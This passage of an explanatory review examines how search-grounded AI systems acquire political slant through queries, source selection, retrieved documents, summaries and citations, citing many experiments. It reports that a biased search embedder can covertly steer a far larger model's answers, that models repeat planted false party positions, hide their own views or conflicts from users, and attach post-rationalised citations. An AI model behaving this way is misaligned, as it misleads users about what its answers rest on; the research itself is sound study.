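Lily Ray, who wrote the article, suspects that OpenAI is using these searches to filter out spam, although they may also be cheaper. In a batch of about 20 legal questions, ChatGPT cited only government websites. Those seem a sensible source for someone who wants to know what benefits they can claim, but on whether voting should be compulsory, they will mostly explain and defend the existing rules. Relying on them could therefore favour compulsory voting in Australia and voluntary voting in Britain.

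Models also put possible answers into their queries. In a small sample collected from one account in Dubai, 21 of ChatGPT's 27 first queries named brands that the user hadn't mentioned. ChatGPT cited the brands named in a query 69% of the time, but it cited only 2% of the pages it merely fetched. The sample was mostly about software, but a model that added the name of a famous supporter of compulsory voting to its query would presumably give that person's arguments a similar advantage.

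The model's discretion varies by product. PPC Land's *What ChatGPT actually searches for* reports that Perplexity averages 1.4 queries per question and mostly just shortens the user's wording, while Grok averages 6.8. According to Southern, a journalist at Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT often switches to English for its background searches, and OpenAI doesn't explain how ChatGPT chooses the language. Someone in Brazil, where voting is compulsory, might ask about that rule in Portuguese and get arguments written for countries without it.

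There is less evidence about contested topics. In Convovo's test on the US midterms, GPT and Grok each looked up candidates' positions, but on different issues. These choices involve values because they determine which issues count in favour of a candidate. Grok's choices may reflect hidden instructions rather than its own preferences.

Users' assumptions also affect queries. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, asked ten models factual questions about fictional people and institutions, sometimes adding a wrong guess and asking the model to check it. After a wrong guess, the two GPT-5.6 models were 41 and 55.5 percentage points less likely to retrieve any document supporting the correct answer. Three Claude models showed no detectable effect. The drop may have been partly because a query that repeats the wrong name will match documents containing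 that name. A person who asks a model to confirm that compulsory voting is undemocratic might get a similarly narrow search, though the experiment didn't test opinions.

The first documents a model finds can change its later queries. In *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues (a different Xiao) ran a public research agent on 36 debate topics. They paired runs that began with the same query, but put supporting documents first in one run and opposing documents first in the other. By the fourth round, the two runs had different queries in 64% of the pairs. In such cases, whoever ranked the first results has influenced the queries the model writes.

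Changing a query's wording does not always change the politics of the results. *The Role of Search Engines* (2025) compared neutral and negative queries on LGBTIQ+ topics in Germany, France and the UK. Negative wording had only a minor effect on the political leaning of results from Google and Bing, but a larger effect on those from the smaller engines Yandex and Mojeek. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) found that simple rewriting by a model can even reduce bias, roughly halving a measure of search tools' biases towards features such as short or repetitive text. However, *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025) suggests that when a question has several meanings, models tend to expand the popular one and overlook the rest.

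### Reliability or political sympathy?

The main objection to calling any of this bias is that some publishers are more reliable than others. A sentence is better evidence when it comes from a newspaper that corrects its mistakes than when it comes from an anonymous account. So preferring one source to another isn't necessarily irrational, even when their text is identical. Large American newspapers such as the New York Times also tend to have more Democratic than Republican readers. A model that chose sources only for their reliability might therefore cite more left-leaning outlets, which could in principle explain all of Dai and colleagues' result.

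Using publishers with no politics is one way to separate the two explanations. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts about fictional people and things, such as different birth dates, from invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals. The models generally favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with higher circulations and accounts with more followers. Since none of these sources had a known political position, the models must rate credibility partly on grounds other than party sympathy.

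Models' choices also depend on a source's expertise. When Khan and colleagues attached journal names to research papers, models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health papers but only 19% for computer vision papers. Song and colleagues found that websites whose items met users' requirements well tended to get higher preference scores.

Models' rough idea of credibility doesn't always lead to good judgments. Schuster and colleagues could reverse models' preferences just by repeating the less credible source's claim, which doesn't make it any truer. Khan and colleagues found that models treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether it was given as a number of years or a founding date. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but only 53% when it was identified by its X handle.

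These mistakes are evidence of crude shortcuts rather than political preference. The best evidence for a political preference is the slight left lean that remained when Dai and colleagues removed the outlets' names, but that lean could have come from differences in style or clarity between the articles.

A better test would vary politics and reliability separately. Researchers could pair left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with equally good records of accuracy, and pair outlets with the same politics but different records. If models chose only by reliability, they would pick left and right equally often in the first set and the more accurate outlet in the second. Dai and colleagues and Khan and colleagues sorted their news outlets by political leaning, so their results can't show how much each factor contributes. Still, the results with invented sources make it unlikely that political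 sympathy is the whole explanation.

Even if the test showed that models chose sources only for their reliability, somebody would still have had to decide what counts as reliable. One newspaper might get every turnout figure right but never interview people who object to voting on religious grounds, while another interviews them but gets more figures wrong. Which is the better source depends on whether errors or omissions matter more. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* (2026), a researcher's summary of a study of ChatGPT's searches about politicians, argues that neutrality should mean accurate information and transparent sources, not equal room for each side. That standard is reasonable, but people who think voters should hear every side will reject it. The study also found that ChatGPT repeatedly opened Wikipedia but rarely cited it and usually classed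 it as untrustworthy, so ChatGPT's standard of reliability isn't transparent to readers.

A newspaper's record of accuracy is a good reason to believe its report that fines for not voting raise turnout, but a much weaker reason to prefer its editorial on whether the increase is worth the loss of freedom. A small civil-liberties group with no reporters could have the better argument. A model that ranks publishers the same way for factual reports and editorials will give more space to the values of people who write for well-regarded institutions, even if it has no political preferences of its own.

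## Does the answer follow the documents or the model?

A model could pick its sources fairly and still write an answer that ignores them. To measure how closely answers follow documents, researchers have to control what the model reads. Yang and colleagues did this with 210 questions on 42 controversial topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription. Their collection already held arguments on both sides of each topic. They had a language model write 588 more short documents, half in favour and half against, and added documents for only one side at a time. Two people checked 252 of the new documents and, after a review of doubtful cases, judged all 252 one-sided but supported by their sources.

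Claude Opus 4.8 then answered each question in three to five sentences, using the five documents that the search step ranked highest.

| Documents added per topic | Share of the topic's arguments | Stance score, added documents in favour | Stance score, added documents against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | -0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | -0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | -0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | -0.325 |

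With nothing added, the score was +0.043. Each increase in the number of added documents moved the answers further, in both directions.

The added documents made up only 18.9% of the collection but a larger share of the five documents the model read, which may help explain the large shift. On average, 1.74 of the five were added documents when the team had added arguments in favour (about 35%), and 1.42 when it had added arguments against (about 28%). Yang and colleagues don't report which side the other documents took. If they were evenly split, the five documents had an average stance of about +0.35 in the first case and -0.28 in the second. On this rough estimate, the scores of Claude's answers were close to the average stance of the documents it read.

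The instructions required the model to use only the retrieved documents, to answer directly, and not to refuse or complain that the documents were insufficient. An assistant without those instructions might follow its documents less closely.

### How much the choice of model still mattered

Yang and colleagues also gave four other models the same questions and documents, at the 18.9% level. The last two columns are calculated from their scores.

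| Model | Added documents in favour | Added documents against | Distance between the scores | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 | -0.314 | 0.81 | +0.09 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.370 | -0.424 | 0.79 | -0.03 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.435 | -0.353 | 0.79 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | -0.325 | 0.70 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.318 | -0.095 | 0.41 | +0.11 |

The source effect is the difference between a model's two scores, and it ranges from 0.41 to 0.81. The model effect is the spread of scores across models, which is 0.18 when the added documents were in favour and 0.33 when they were against. For every model, then, swapping the documents changed the answers more than swapping the model did.

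Gemma accounts for most of the model effect. Without it, the spread in the "against" column falls to 0.11, which could easily be chance, since each score has a margin of error of roughly ±0.1. Gemma's higher refusal rate doesn't explain its result. The team left out nine of Gemma's answers in that column, but if all nine had been against, its score would still have been only about -0.13.

The models differed more in how far they moved than in which side they favoured overall. Their midpoints all lie between -0.03 and +0.11, but a midpoint near zero on any stance score doesn't rule out consistent political views.

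Yang and colleagues did not run the models without documents, so their figures can't show how much influence grounding removed. A spread of 0.18 means that documents removed most of the difference if the models would have been 0.6 apart without them, but almost none if they would have been 0.2 apart. Two other teams compared older models with and without documents.

### Answers with and without documents

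In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) asked six models 200 political questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer to choose from. A score of -1 means the model always chose the liberal answer, and +1 means it always chose the conservative one. Each model answered once from training alone and once after reading the search step's top-ranked document.

| Model | No documents | One document |
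|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | -0.85 | -0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | -0.89 | -0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | -0.81 | -0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | -0.81 | -0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | -0.14 | -0.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | -0.02 |

The gap between the most and least liberal models fell from 0.89 to 0.50. The retrieved documents leaned liberal, with a score of -0.43, and the four models with strong leanings all ended up close to that score. The larger Gemma model's score barely changed.

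Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran a similar test with a collection split evenly between liberal and conservative statements. Negative scores are liberal. With five documents, Llama 3.1 8B went from -0.72 to -0.25 and Qwen 2.5 7B from -0.80 to -0.42. Among the questions it answered, Mistral 7B also moved toward zero, from about -0.65 to -0.38. Its overall score moved the other way, from -0.225 to -0.365, because refusals count as zero and it refused 65.5% of the questions without documents but only 4.5% with them. When only answered questions are counted, Gemma 2 9B went from about -0.91, based on just 22 answers, to -0.20.

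After this correction, the average score of the four models moved from about -0.77 without documents to -0.31 with them, so the documents removed more than half of the models' shared liberal lean. The gap between the most and least liberal models hardly changed, from 0.26 to 0.22. A researcher who measured only the differences between models would have concluded that grounding had little effect.

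By reducing refusals, grounding can also increase a model's influence. A model that refuses to say whether voting should be compulsory has no influence on that question, but it gains some if documents lead it to answer and part of its leaning remains. Similarly, in Convovo's election test, Grok mostly named a candidate only when it could search.

In both studies the model had to pick one of two answers, and Zhao and colleagues told it to base its choice on the documents. People rarely use an assistant this way. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones, apart from the largest Llama. So the studies show that documents can reduce a model's leaning without eliminating it, but the exact percentages probably don't apply to current products.

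### Bias in the search step

An embedder is the component that matches documents to a query. Kim and colleagues trained versions of a small embedder to prefer conservative documents to different degrees, and connected 20 of them to each of the six models. The lean of the answers rose roughly in a straight line with the lean of the documents, which the team describes as

R = s × E + L + ε.

R is the lean of the answers, E is the lean of the retrieved documents, and L is the model's lean without documents. The sensitivity, s, is 0 if the documents' lean has no effect on the answers and 1 if it carries over in full. The last term, ε, covers everything else, such as how relevant the documents are.

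Read literally, the formula implies that a model keeps its whole leaning when the documents are balanced, unless ε cancels it. For Llama 405B, ε cancelled nearly all of it. The model scored -0.81 without documents, but its answers were balanced when the documents scored +0.04, which is almost even. Mistral's answers were balanced only when the documents scored +0.53, or roughly three conservative documents for every liberal one. An even set of documents would therefore have produced balanced answers from Llama 405B but liberal answers from Mistral.

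The embedder had 109 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while the largest Llama model had nearly 4,000 times as many. So whoever supplies the search component can change the politics of a far larger model's answers without access to that model. Users would have no obvious way to notice, since every document could be genuine and accurate.

The order of the documents also matters, but how much depends on the model. On political questions, Zhao and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma gave more weight to documents near the top of the list, while Qwen spread its weight more evenly. If a search company moved a page about compulsory voting from fifth place to first, the change would probably affect some models' answers more than others'.

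Documents can also introduce a bias that the model hardly showed before. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, tested 16 models on questions about social stereotypes. In one example, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the question is which was the secretary. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown". Each model answered without retrieval, and then with ten sentences retrieved from a collection. When the collection contained only stereotypes, all 16 models gave more stereotyped answers to gender questions that the text left open.

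Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers almost equally often. With the stereotyped collection, it gave the stereotyped answer 12 percentage points more often than the opposite one. Averaged over several models, the documents had much less effect when the text stated who had taken the notes. The facts also leave value questions open, so documents might be especially influential there, although guessing someone's sex from a job title is a different task from weighing turnout against liberty.

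### When documents contradict the model

Models follow some documents more than others. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of real web passages with opposite answers to a question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and counted how often the model's answer agreed with each passage. Models agreed most often with passages that closely matched the question, and adding a line saying that a passage was about the question made agreement substantially more likely. Scientific references made little difference or even reduced agreement. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old. If newer models behave the same way, a campaign group could gain influence by putting "Should voting be compulsory?" at the top of its page.

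Wan and colleagues told the models to rely only on the passages, to keep the models' own views out of the results. Later experiments gave models documents that contradicted what they had learned. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where parties stood on issues in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. In one condition, the researchers replaced a party's real position with that of its most distant opponent. The models mostly reported the false position as given. Their average score for accuracy, neutrality and suitable confidence stayed within one percentage point of the 97% they reached with the correct documents.

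The models' priors showed when the evidence was missing or unclear. When the researchers removed the relevant passage, GPT-5.4 always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen usually said the evidence was missing, but still used prior knowledge in some answers. In the German test, but not the Dutch one, GPT and Qwen often followed the first of two contradictory passages. Peters and colleagues suspect priors played a part, since the first passage was usually the party's real position.

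*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) reports more resistance to the documents. When a document contradicted what the models had learned in training, GPT and Claude kept to the learned answer more often than Gemini and the open models did. Only about a third of all responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in their explanation to the user.

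These findings may differ because the tasks differed. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that, on factual questions, the task setup had more effect than the choice of model on whether a model followed a document that contradicted its own knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models relied more on their own knowledge when a document was less plausible. A document that reports an unexpected party position is still fairly plausible, because parties do change their positions.

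### Moral questions

Those conflicts were all about facts. The closest tests on moral questions put an opposing view or argument in the prompt, not in retrieved documents. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) presented models with views on moral dilemmas that differed from their own by varying amounts. The models often moved towards views close to their own, but they adopted opposing views much less once the difference passed a threshold, which varied by model. In a check on other kinds of question, three of the four models did not clearly show this pattern.

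*Echoes of Agreement* (2025) gave models arguments for or against political and moral claims. The models' positions changed significantly overall, and sometimes reversed on questions about punishment and civil obedience. They hardly changed on other claims, including "our race has many superior qualities". If retrieved documents work like arguments in a prompt, they could probably change a model's answer on compulsory voting, but not on racial superiority.

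Here, as with propaganda, the influence that remains with the model is a safeguard, although its makers decide which views get this protection.

How people ask also affects how much a model's own position shapes its reply. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six current models on 220 contested questions without any documents. All six argued an assigned side at nearly full strength, whichever side they had picked when forced to choose. But when a user mentioned leaning one way and wanted help thinking the question through, the models' own positions affected their replies, most strongly on moral questions and least on public policy. Of the replies that argued against the user's position, 85% did not mention that the model had a view of its own.

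The instructions in Yang and colleagues' experiment resembled an order to argue a case more than a request for advice, so their results may understate a model's influence on someone who asks, "I live in a country that fines non-voters. Should I stay at home anyway?"

Pradhan and colleagues also found that a model can hold a position internally that its answers don't show. Ministral 14B followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, yet the researchers could use its internal activity to identify with 88% accuracy (against a 53% baseline) which side it would have chosen on its own. A model that follows its documents may similarly keep a leaning that reappears when the documents are vague or the instructions change.

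### A fixed quota of documents

Yang and colleagues tested a way to keep one-sided documents from dominating an answer. A small classifier model labels the 20 highest-ranked documents as for, against or neutral. The system then gives the main model the two highest-ranked documents on each side and one neutral document. If one kind is missing, the system searches as far as the 50th result. The team also tried warning the model that its documents might be unbalanced and telling it to weigh the best evidence on each side.

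| What Claude Opus 4.8 received (18.9% share) | Added documents in favour | Added documents against |
|---|---|---|
| Top five documents | +0.373 | -0.325 |
| Top five documents and the instruction | +0.256 | -0.291 |
| Quota | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Quota and the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Most of the effect came from the quota. The instruction alone had little effect, probably because it can't supply an argument that the model hasn't read. Picking five documents for varied content was less reliable, because documents can use different words and arguments and still all take the same side. When the added documents were against, this method selected slightly fewer of them than the quota did, but the answers still scored -0.148.

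With the quota and the instruction together, the other four models' scores all fell between -0.034 and +0.063, so the choice of model made almost no difference to the average. This may be partly because the models stopped taking sides. The error margins around Gemma's scores became so narrow that nearly all its answers must have been neutral. Neutral answers would suit someone who wants an overview of the debate, but perhaps not someone who wants a recommendation.

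An operator can publish a quota in advance, like a broadcaster's equal-time rule, so its supporters can argue that it takes a value judgment away from the model and the search ranking. Yang and colleagues did not adjust their quota to improve their results. The quota also limits every side equally, so no one has to decide which documents are propaganda.

But equal space isn't always fair. Using two documents for each side on whether vaccines cause autism would give a refuted claim as much room as the evidence against it, which is usually called false balance. So someone has to decide which questions are really contested. Yang and colleagues took their topics from a public list of controversial issues, so others had already made that decision. Zhao and colleagues, who also aimed for an even split, say this target came from how they designed their questions and isn't a general requirement.

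A quota could also help unreliable sources. If the only pages on one side come from a propaganda network, the system will search as far as the 50th result to find them and reserve up to two places for them. A ranking based on reliability might have left them out.

Any equal-space rule also requires a decision about how many sides there are, and this one allows only two. Some people would require citizens to go to the polling station but let them cast a blank ballot, and others would pay people to vote. The classifier has to label both proposals as for, against or neutral, and the five documents may then include neither proposal.

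The classifier also makes mistakes, some of which affect the balance. On a question about electronic voting machines, two documents supported the machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier labelled both as against. As a result, the model received four documents in favour, one neutral and none against. These included more of the added documents than it would have received without the quota. On birth control, the system found no neutral document and filled the empty place with a third document in favour.

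A quota therefore makes a value judgment openly rather than avoiding one. For compulsory voting, that is still better than leaving the balance to a ranking that nobody outside the search company can inspect, but a quota would often make answers worse on questions that evidence can mostly settle.

A quota also can't control how the model weighs the documents it receives. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) cites earlier research in which models tended to stick with what they had already learned when given evidence both for and against it. The model also selects which facts to take from each document, even when the set is balanced. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) used such a set, giving models one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article for each question.

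## What do excerpts and summaries keep, drop and stress?

Suppose a page on compulsory voting contains four facts (invented for this example). Turnout rose from 62% to 89% after the country began fining non-voters. The fine is about the price of a restaurant meal. The share of blank and spoiled ballots doubled. Last year the courts fined 40,000 people, most of them on low incomes.

A summary with room for two facts could use the first two or the last two. Every sentence in either summary would be true and would link to the same page, but most readers would think well of the policy after the first summary and badly of it after the second. To measure this informational bias, researchers need to know what the summary left out.

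### How PoliFrameQA counts biased facts

*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* introduced PoliFrameQA, a test that compares a model's answer with a list of the facts in its sources. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to help write 1,907 questions, each about an event covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. They kept a question only if it could be answered from each of the three articles alone. Otherwise, a model might have relied on one side simply because the other articles lacked relevant information.

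GPT-4o-mini then answered each question three times, using one article at a time. Another model split these answers into about 71,400 short factual statements. Around 47,000 of them appeared on more than one side. Of those that appeared on only one side, the team labelled about 5,200 as biased, meaning that including them could sway a reader who hadn't seen the other accounts.

Next, each model under test read all three articles and wrote its own answer. Let A be the facts in that answer, N the facts on the list that are not biased (without duplicates), B all the biased facts, and B_k the biased facts from side k. The three measures are:

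coverage = |N ∩ A| / |N|

bias ratio = |B ∩ A| / |A|

bias from side k = |B_k ∩ A| / |B_k|

For example, if the articles offer 20 unbiased facts and the answer includes nine, its coverage is 0.45. If the answer contains 20 facts and two are biased, its bias ratio is 0.10. If the right-leaning article offers three biased facts and the answer uses two, the bias from the right is 0.67. Coverage matters because a model could avoid nearly all bias by leaving out nearly all the facts.

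People only moderately agree about which facts are biased. Five annotators judged most of a sample of 594 facts. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.29 on a version that allows for how rarely they chose "biased". The automatic system that labelled the full collection matched the annotators' majority view somewhat better than one annotator matched the other four, but a different panel would probably have judged different facts to be biased.

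The labels also cover more than the selection of true facts. The whole panel marked "Rod Blagojevich undermined democracy", a sentence about a former governor of Illinois, as biased, though it is closer to a value judgment than to a fact chosen for effect. So the test measures how much of both selected facts and value judgments gets into answers, which makes it useful for studying influence over values but a less pure measure of informational bias.

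### Slant carries over, but not clearly from one side

These are the results for the four models the researchers compared on all 1,907 questions. They left out GPT-4o-mini because it had written the reference answers.

| Model | Coverage | Bias ratio | Bias from left | Bias from centre | Bias from right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.476 | 0.076 | 0.552 | 0.565 | 0.596 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.565 | 0.102 | 0.602 | 0.603 | 0.612 |
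| TxGemma 9B | 0.542 | 0.108 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.546 | 0.109 | 0.565 | 0.524 | 0.542 |

Every model included roughly half or more of the biased facts from each side and roughly half of the unbiased facts. The two shares come from somewhat different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that these models did little to filter out slanted material. If a page on compulsory voting stresses the fines and never mentions turnout, a summary by one of these models will probably do much the same.

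The evidence that models favour one side's slant is much weaker. All four models reproduced biased facts from articles on the right more often than those from centrist articles, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for this gap includes zero for every model. For Llama 2, it runs from -1.3 to +7.5 points. The researchers also reran three of the models on 100 questions with different random seeds, and the gap sometimes changed direction for two of them. Several newer models reproduced biased facts from centrist articles most often.

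Newer and larger models did no better overall. On 500 of the questions, the bias ratios of eight Qwen and Llama models ranged from 0.079 to 0.120. Llama 2 7B had the lowest, while the newer Llama 3.1 scored 0.118 with 8 billion parameters and 0.120 with 70 billion. Qwen2.5 improved from 0.115 with 7 billion parameters to 0.090 with 72 billion, but the larger version reproduced a greater share of the biased facts from all three sides. The team tested none of today's leading models, which may handle sources differently.

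### Less bias, but fewer facts

The researchers tried four ways to reduce the bias. Two were prompt instructions: a brief request for neutrality and an explanation of what left, centre and right reporting look like. The other two retrained the model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to produce the less biased one.

All four methods lowered both the bias ratio and coverage. The neutrality instruction reduced Qwen2 7B's bias ratio from 0.100 to 0.067 and its coverage from 0.540 to 0.428. One of the retraining methods cut the model's bias ratio to 0.024, but coverage fell to 0.206, so the answers lost more than half of their original unbiased facts. The team concluded that the methods worked mainly by making models say less.

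After that retraining, Qwen2 reproduced 64% to 69% of each side's biased facts, up from about 60%, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. If an answer contains fewer facts in total and more of the biased ones, its bias ratio should rise, yet the ratio fell by three quarters. Perhaps the averages cover different sets of answers, but the researchers don't explain the discrepancy. None of the methods removed biased facts while keeping the other facts.

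*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) found a similar drawback when 13 open models summarised left, centre and right articles together. Prompts meant to reduce bias made the summaries mention fewer of the people and organisations in the articles, and hardly changed how closely the summaries matched the articles' attitudes towards the most prominent ones. The models also gave too little room to centrist views, although this result relies on a classifier that sorts text by its politics, and centrist sentences may be hard for it to recognise.

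The team scored the summaries on whether they gave each side an equal share and on whether they gave each side the same share it had in the sources. No summary can do both when the sources are uneven, and the same is true when choosing pages for an answer.

### Which cited pages reach the text

An answer's citations can look more varied than its text. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang and colleagues compared the pages AI search systems cited with the content of the answers. They ran 11,000 queries on GPT-4o-mini, with and without web search, and on Google.

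The systems drew on very different sources. The 100 websites that GPT cited most had a 25% overlap with the 100 that appeared most in Google's ordinary results. Google's AI Overviews had a 68% overlap with the ordinary results. Encyclopedias and reference sites supplied 27% of GPT's citations and about 10% of those in AI Overviews. Social media and forums supplied 0.1% of GPT's citations and 8.5% of those in AI Overviews.

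For a sample of answers, the researchers then estimated how strongly each cited page's text supported the answer's statements, and compared each page's score with the average for that answer. In AI Overviews, Wikipedia pages scored 5.4 percentage points above average, while social media and forum pages scored 22.1 points below it and pages with a negative tone scored 13.8 points below. With GPT, Wikipedia's advantage was 2.6 points, and the effect of negative tone was too small to distinguish from chance. A link to Reddit in an AI Overview may therefore suggest that the answer reflects ordinary people's views even though it includes very little of the discussion.

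Page length may explain part of this. Pages under 200 words scored 17.7 points below average in AI Overviews, and forum posts are often short. The scores measure only how well a page's text matches the answer, so they can't show whether the model processed a page but left its content out.

Most of the queries were factual, but the same patterns could matter on contested questions. Someone fined for not voting while caring for a sick parent might write a short, angry post on a forum. That post would have all three features associated with less use in AI Overviews. A system that doesn't favor either side on compulsory voting could therefore still make little use of accounts from people the policy burdens. This wouldn't necessarily help the government's side, since both systems also under-used government pages.

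### What happens to "perhaps"

Huang and colleagues also counted tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the words in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search and 1.5% with it, a fall of 40%. Because the model was the same, search is the likely cause. They also report a fall of 60%, but that compares GPT without search to Google's AI Overviews, which use a different model and a terser format, so it doesn't isolate the effect of grounding.

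Even the 40% figure can mislead. Search lengthened GPT's answers from an average of 87 words to 140, so a typical answer contained about two tentative words with or without search. Words that express certainty also became rarer, falling from 1.0% of the text to 0.7%. And a model should hedge less if a search has settled the facts, such as the date a law took effect.

A search can't settle a question of values in this way. In "Compulsory voting arguably makes elections fairer", the word "arguably" signals that reasonable people might disagree. Without it, the judgment reads like a finding, as it does when an attribution is dropped. If the cited page included a hedge, the summary has made the judgment firmer than it was in the source. The audit didn't test this. A direct test would be to ask one model contested questions with and without search, and compare the hedges in its answers with those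 in the pages it retrieved.

### Tone and moral language

Earlier experiments found that models sometimes add a slant when they summarise. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared 27 systems' summaries of BBC articles with summaries written by people. They looked for framing, meaning choices of emphasis or wording that favour one interpretation. In one case, the human summary reported a study's finding that burgers and sausages in South Africa contained donkey, water buffalo and goat meat, while a model wrote that the country had "been hit by a growing scandal". About 53% of the human summaries of political news contained framing, and nearly all of the more capable models had a higher rate. Three GPT models labelled the summaries, and the researchers corrected the results using 320 examples that experts had checked.

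*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that four small or older models changed the overall sentiment of a text in about 22% of summaries. For news interviews, between 7% and 9% of summaries turned a neutral interview negative and between 9% and 13% turned a negative one neutral, so an average could hide most of these changes. About 6% of summaries also gave too much weight to the beginning of the text, which in a debate on compulsory voting, for example, would favour whichever guest spoke first.

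More recent products mostly reduce political slant. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political news articles from three browsers with built-in AI. On average, about 31% of slanted articles got a less slanted summary, and about 95% of neutral articles got a neutral one. Of the articles that expressed anger, 56% got a less angry summary. This is the best evidence against the idea that models routinely add political slant when they summarise, although it covers summaries of single articles, not answers that combine several sources.

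The browsers differed considerably, however. The table shows how often each one toned down a given kind of article.

| Browser | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Favourable to Republicans | Hostile to Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 34% | 53% | 53% | 24% |
| Google Chrome | 30% | 28% | 40% | 24% |
| Perplexity Comet | 21% | 19% | 31% | 20% |

All three browsers summarised the same articles, so the differences between rows come mostly from the models, although each company's hidden instructions may contribute. Edge toned down right-leaning articles almost three times as often as Comet did. All three softened praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them, but on average they softened praise and criticism of Democrats about equally often. Someone who read only the summaries might therefore get a slightly worse impression of Republicans than someone who read the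 articles.

Xia and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry may arise because the articles express praise and criticism differently. For example, an article might praise a politician mostly through adjectives, which a summary can easily drop, but criticise one by reporting a court case, which a summary has to mention. GPT-5.2 rated the slant, and its ratings matched people's in 80% of cases in a small check.

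These results are compatible with PoliFrameQA's. Xia and colleagues defined slant by framing, tone and evaluative language. A summary can drop an article's angry adjectives, and so look more neutral than the article, while keeping its one-sided choice of facts.

Operators can also adjust a model's temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness there is in its choice of words. Salari, Amamou and colleagues (*How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, 2026) tested whether temperature changes how much ideology an answer picks up from its sources. They used research papers on COVID-19 treatments, some promoting drugs that health regulators had not approved. Four models' answers resembled the papers more closely when the models could retrieve them. Temperature had a smaller effect than the wording of the prompt, and the resemblance was usually weakest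 at the lowest setting, 0.1.

This is only limited evidence that ideology carries over. The prompts told models to use only the retrieved text or to reflect its ideology, so some resemblance was almost guaranteed. The researchers also measured only the similarity of the texts, without human judges, and an answer can share a paper's vocabulary while rejecting its conclusions. (Answers to Yang and colleagues' one-sided document sets are better evidence, because the labels there recorded which side each answer took.)

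Toning a text down can also remove values its author meant to express. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, studied moral framing, which presents actions as right or wrong. If campaigners condemn a climate plan in strong moral terms, a summary saying they "criticized" it keeps the fact but loses much of the moral judgment. Eight media experts rated Llama 3 70B's summaries of 24 articles. When they explained why they had rated summaries differently, 58% of their remarks about the plain summaries concerned lost moral framing.

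Asking the model to preserve the article's moral framing helped, but the model sometimes moralised neutral passages. This accounted for 14% of the experts' remarks about those summaries, and 23% when the model first listed the article's moral words itself. The problem nearly disappeared when a separate classifier, trained on people's annotations, supplied the list. Those summaries also got the highest average rating, 3.96 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for plain summaries.

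Keeping more of the original quotations may be the simplest way to preserve moral language in a summary. The articles averaged 4.3 quotations and the plain summaries 1.2, while the summaries that preserved moral words averaged between 3.3 and 4.0. A quotation keeps the force of a judgment and shows who made it. But the model still chooses whom to quote, and a summary that quoted supporters of compulsory voting and paraphrased its opponents would be slanted even if every quotation was exact.

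## Do citations show what an answer rests on?

A link at the end of a sentence suggests that the linked page supports the sentence and that the model got the sentence from that page, but either can be true without the other. Citation correctness means that the cited document supports the sentence, while citation faithfulness means that the model also relied on that document rather than attaching it to an answer it already had.

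Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, illustrate the difference with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model that learned the answer in training can write "Berlin" without using its documents, then find and cite one containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". They call this post-rationalisation. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the answer looks the same as if the model had relied on the document.

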